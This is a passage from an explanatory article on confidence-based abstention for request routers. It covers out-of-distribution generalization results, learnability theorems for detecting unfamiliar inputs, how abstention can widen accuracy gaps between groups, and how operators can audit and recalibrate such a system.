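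Only the last two routers learn from the training queries, so only their results show the effect of leaving the training domains. The embedding classifier lost about 4 points and the classifier on internal activations lost about 3. Both drops are small, but the embedding classifier's score was already close to chance (0.5), so it could not fall much further.

Scores also varied widely around the averages. The embedding classifier reached 0.690 on one set of general requests but only 0.482, slightly below chance, on social science questions. The researchers' own method, a classifier on internal activations, ranged from 0.741 on general requests to 0.578 on the humanities.

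Varying the training data had a much larger effect. The next table shows their classifier's AUROC on three test collections it never trained on.

| Test collection | Trained on general requests | Mathematics added | Mathematics and exam questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Mathematics | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.739 |
| Harder exam questions | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.612 |

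Wu and colleagues suggest that the small model's activations contain a shared representation of difficulty, and that varied training data helps the classifier find it. The last row makes me doubt how general that representation is.

Adding mathematics to the training data barely changed the classifier's performance on exam questions, which improved only when it trained on other exam questions. A developer may need training examples of each broad kind of request, and those examples won't help with kinds that nobody has foreseen.

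These results come from single runs, and the main comparison uses one pair of models. RouterXBench tests when to call a larger model, not when to decline, and an AUROC doesn't show what happens to a fixed threshold. The practical harm can be considerable, as it was for Llama when Chuang and colleagues trained their confidence token on one collection of questions and tested it on another.

### What nobody can learn from familiar examples

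Better training can't remove this problem entirely. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2022 paper on when unfamiliar inputs can be detected in principle. It considers algorithms that train only on familiar examples. Detection is learnable if some such algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the examples accumulate, at a guaranteed rate for every situation under consideration.

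If those situations include every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, no algorithm can do this. One obstacle is that a familiar and an unfamiliar input can be identical. "Where is my order?" may come from the shop's customer or from someone who bought elsewhere, and the best response depends on how common each case is. The shop can't learn that from its own customers' messages alone.

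Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Two shops could have identical training data even though only one sells gift vouchers, because neither has received a message about vouchers yet. Any algorithm would then build the same detector for both, and its decision about vouchers would be wrong for one of them.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for a common type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible messages of limited length is finite, but far too large for a shop to collect them all. They also identify easier cases, such as unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but conclude that developers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

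Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary from one situation to another. Under this definition, detection can still be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but it is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, then for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of examples is enough.

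The dentist request may well lie beyond such a gap, but the question about jobs is probably close to ordinary shipping questions. The theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee across a class of situations, so they don't prove that a particular router will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data are more favourable than the worst case. The theorems also assume that the algorithm trains without unfamiliar examples, but a shop can collect some from its own traffic.

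### Why abstention helps some groups less

A threshold can work well on average while doing little for some groups of people, or even making their results worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this by giving each prediction a signed score. The score is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. They call this score the margin, but it isn't the gap between logits described earlier. A score near zero means the model was undecided.

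A threshold of 1 removes every prediction with a signed score between −1 and 1. Accuracy then depends on how many predictions remain on each side. Suppose three groups have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different averages:

| Average signed score | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Coverage with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
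| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The first group started with the highest accuracy and gains the most from abstention. In the third group, confident errors outnumber confident successes, so a stricter threshold leaves a larger share of errors among the answers that remain. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention steadily raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

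The study used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with one label. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the cue is negation words. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model had to identify blond hair, which is much more common among the women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, and the model tended to be least accurate on this group. Its accuracy on them started below 50% and fell further as it abstained more.

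A shop could create such a group by accident. Suppose most of the Spanish messages in its training data were about returns. The router might learn to send anything in Spanish to returns with high confidence, including questions about parcels. Raising the confidence threshold would filter out the router's less confident choices but not these errors.

One remedy is to make the groups' accuracy more equal before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues used a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Abstention then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The developer needs to know each example's group only during training.

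Lenders and colleagues change the abstention rule instead. Their system first looks for groups that the classifier seems to treat unfairly. When a person belongs to one of these groups, the system finds the ten most similar people in a favoured reference group and the ten most similar people outside that reference group, then compares the recorded outcomes of the two sets. If the difference is large, the system marks the prediction unfair. It withholds confident unfair predictions and reverses uncertain ones. It also withholds uncertain predictions that pass the fairness check.

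In a test of income prediction, ordinary abstention and the fairer version both had a target coverage of 80%. Under ordinary abstention, the false negative rate (the share of high earners the classifier labels as low earners) differed by 0.4 between white men and black women, a wider gap than with no abstention. The fairer version reduced the largest gap between groups to 0.2.

It did so without a lower coverage target, but was less accurate than ordinary abstention. A random forest classifier was right 78% of the time without abstention, 83% with ordinary abstention and 80% with the fairer version. Both versions could withhold predictions in about a fifth of cases, and the fairer one used some of that allowance on confident predictions that were often right. On data about criminal reoffending, the two versions were equally accurate, but the fairer one did less to narrow the gaps.

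A router would need some changes to use this method. Reversing a yes-or-no prediction is simple, but a router with three routes has two alternatives to choose from. The system must also know each person's group when it makes a decision, and a shop may not have that information or want to collect it.

### What an operator can monitor

Some changes in traffic are deliberate. An attacker can disguise a hostile request as a familiar one or add text that makes a router abstain needlessly. Whatever the cause, an operator can monitor the abstention rate and samples of both routed and withheld requests for changes.

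The abstention rate is easy to track, but it is a weak measure of errors. In the first table, when out-of-scope requests rise from 2% to 10% of traffic, the abstention rate rises only from 11% to 15%, while selective risk almost doubles. If the out-of-scope 2% all become questions about jobs, which the router accepts, the abstention rate falls to 9.8% even though the router exceeds its error limit. A sudden change in the rate is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

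To estimate selective risk, someone has to check a random sample of routed requests. The sample must include requests the router was confident about, because questions like the one about shipping jobs may score as high as genuine shipping requests. If the true error rate is 3.9%, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 1.2. A small weekly audit could therefore miss a gradual increase in the error rate for some time.

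An overall sample also contains little information about small groups. If 2% of customers write in Spanish, a sample of 1,000 messages will include only about 20 of theirs. The shop could check an extra 200 Spanish messages, as long as it weights Spanish messages by their actual share of all messages when it calculates the overall error rate. This works only for groups the operator has thought to examine.

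Withheld requests need a separate audit, and the router should record which route it would have chosen for each one. The operator can then count how many the router would have routed correctly and notice new kinds of request. If withheld requests already go to a clerk, the clerk's work produces most of the labels this audit needs. But these labels don't cover out-of-scope requests that the router accepted, so retraining the router on them alone may not correct its confident errors. If a customer gives up when the router asks a question, there may also be too little information to label the request.

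The developer can use a fresh random sample of all traffic to recalibrate the score and choose a new threshold. Suppose 10% of the shop's requests are now out of scope, and a stricter threshold accepts 20% of those and 75% of in-scope requests, with 1.5% of the accepted in-scope requests misrouted. Selective risk falls from 7.6% to 4.3%, but coverage falls from 85% to 69.5%. The new threshold will suit only traffic like the new sample, and it won't improve a score that ranks requests badly.

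Sometimes it is better to retrain the router. When Kamath and colleagues trained their system on data from the same collection as the unfamiliar test questions, retraining the question-answering model worked better than training a calibrator. If the audits turn up hundreds of parcel questions in unfamiliar wording, the shop can add them to the router's training data so that it learns to route such questions rather than just withhold them more reliably.
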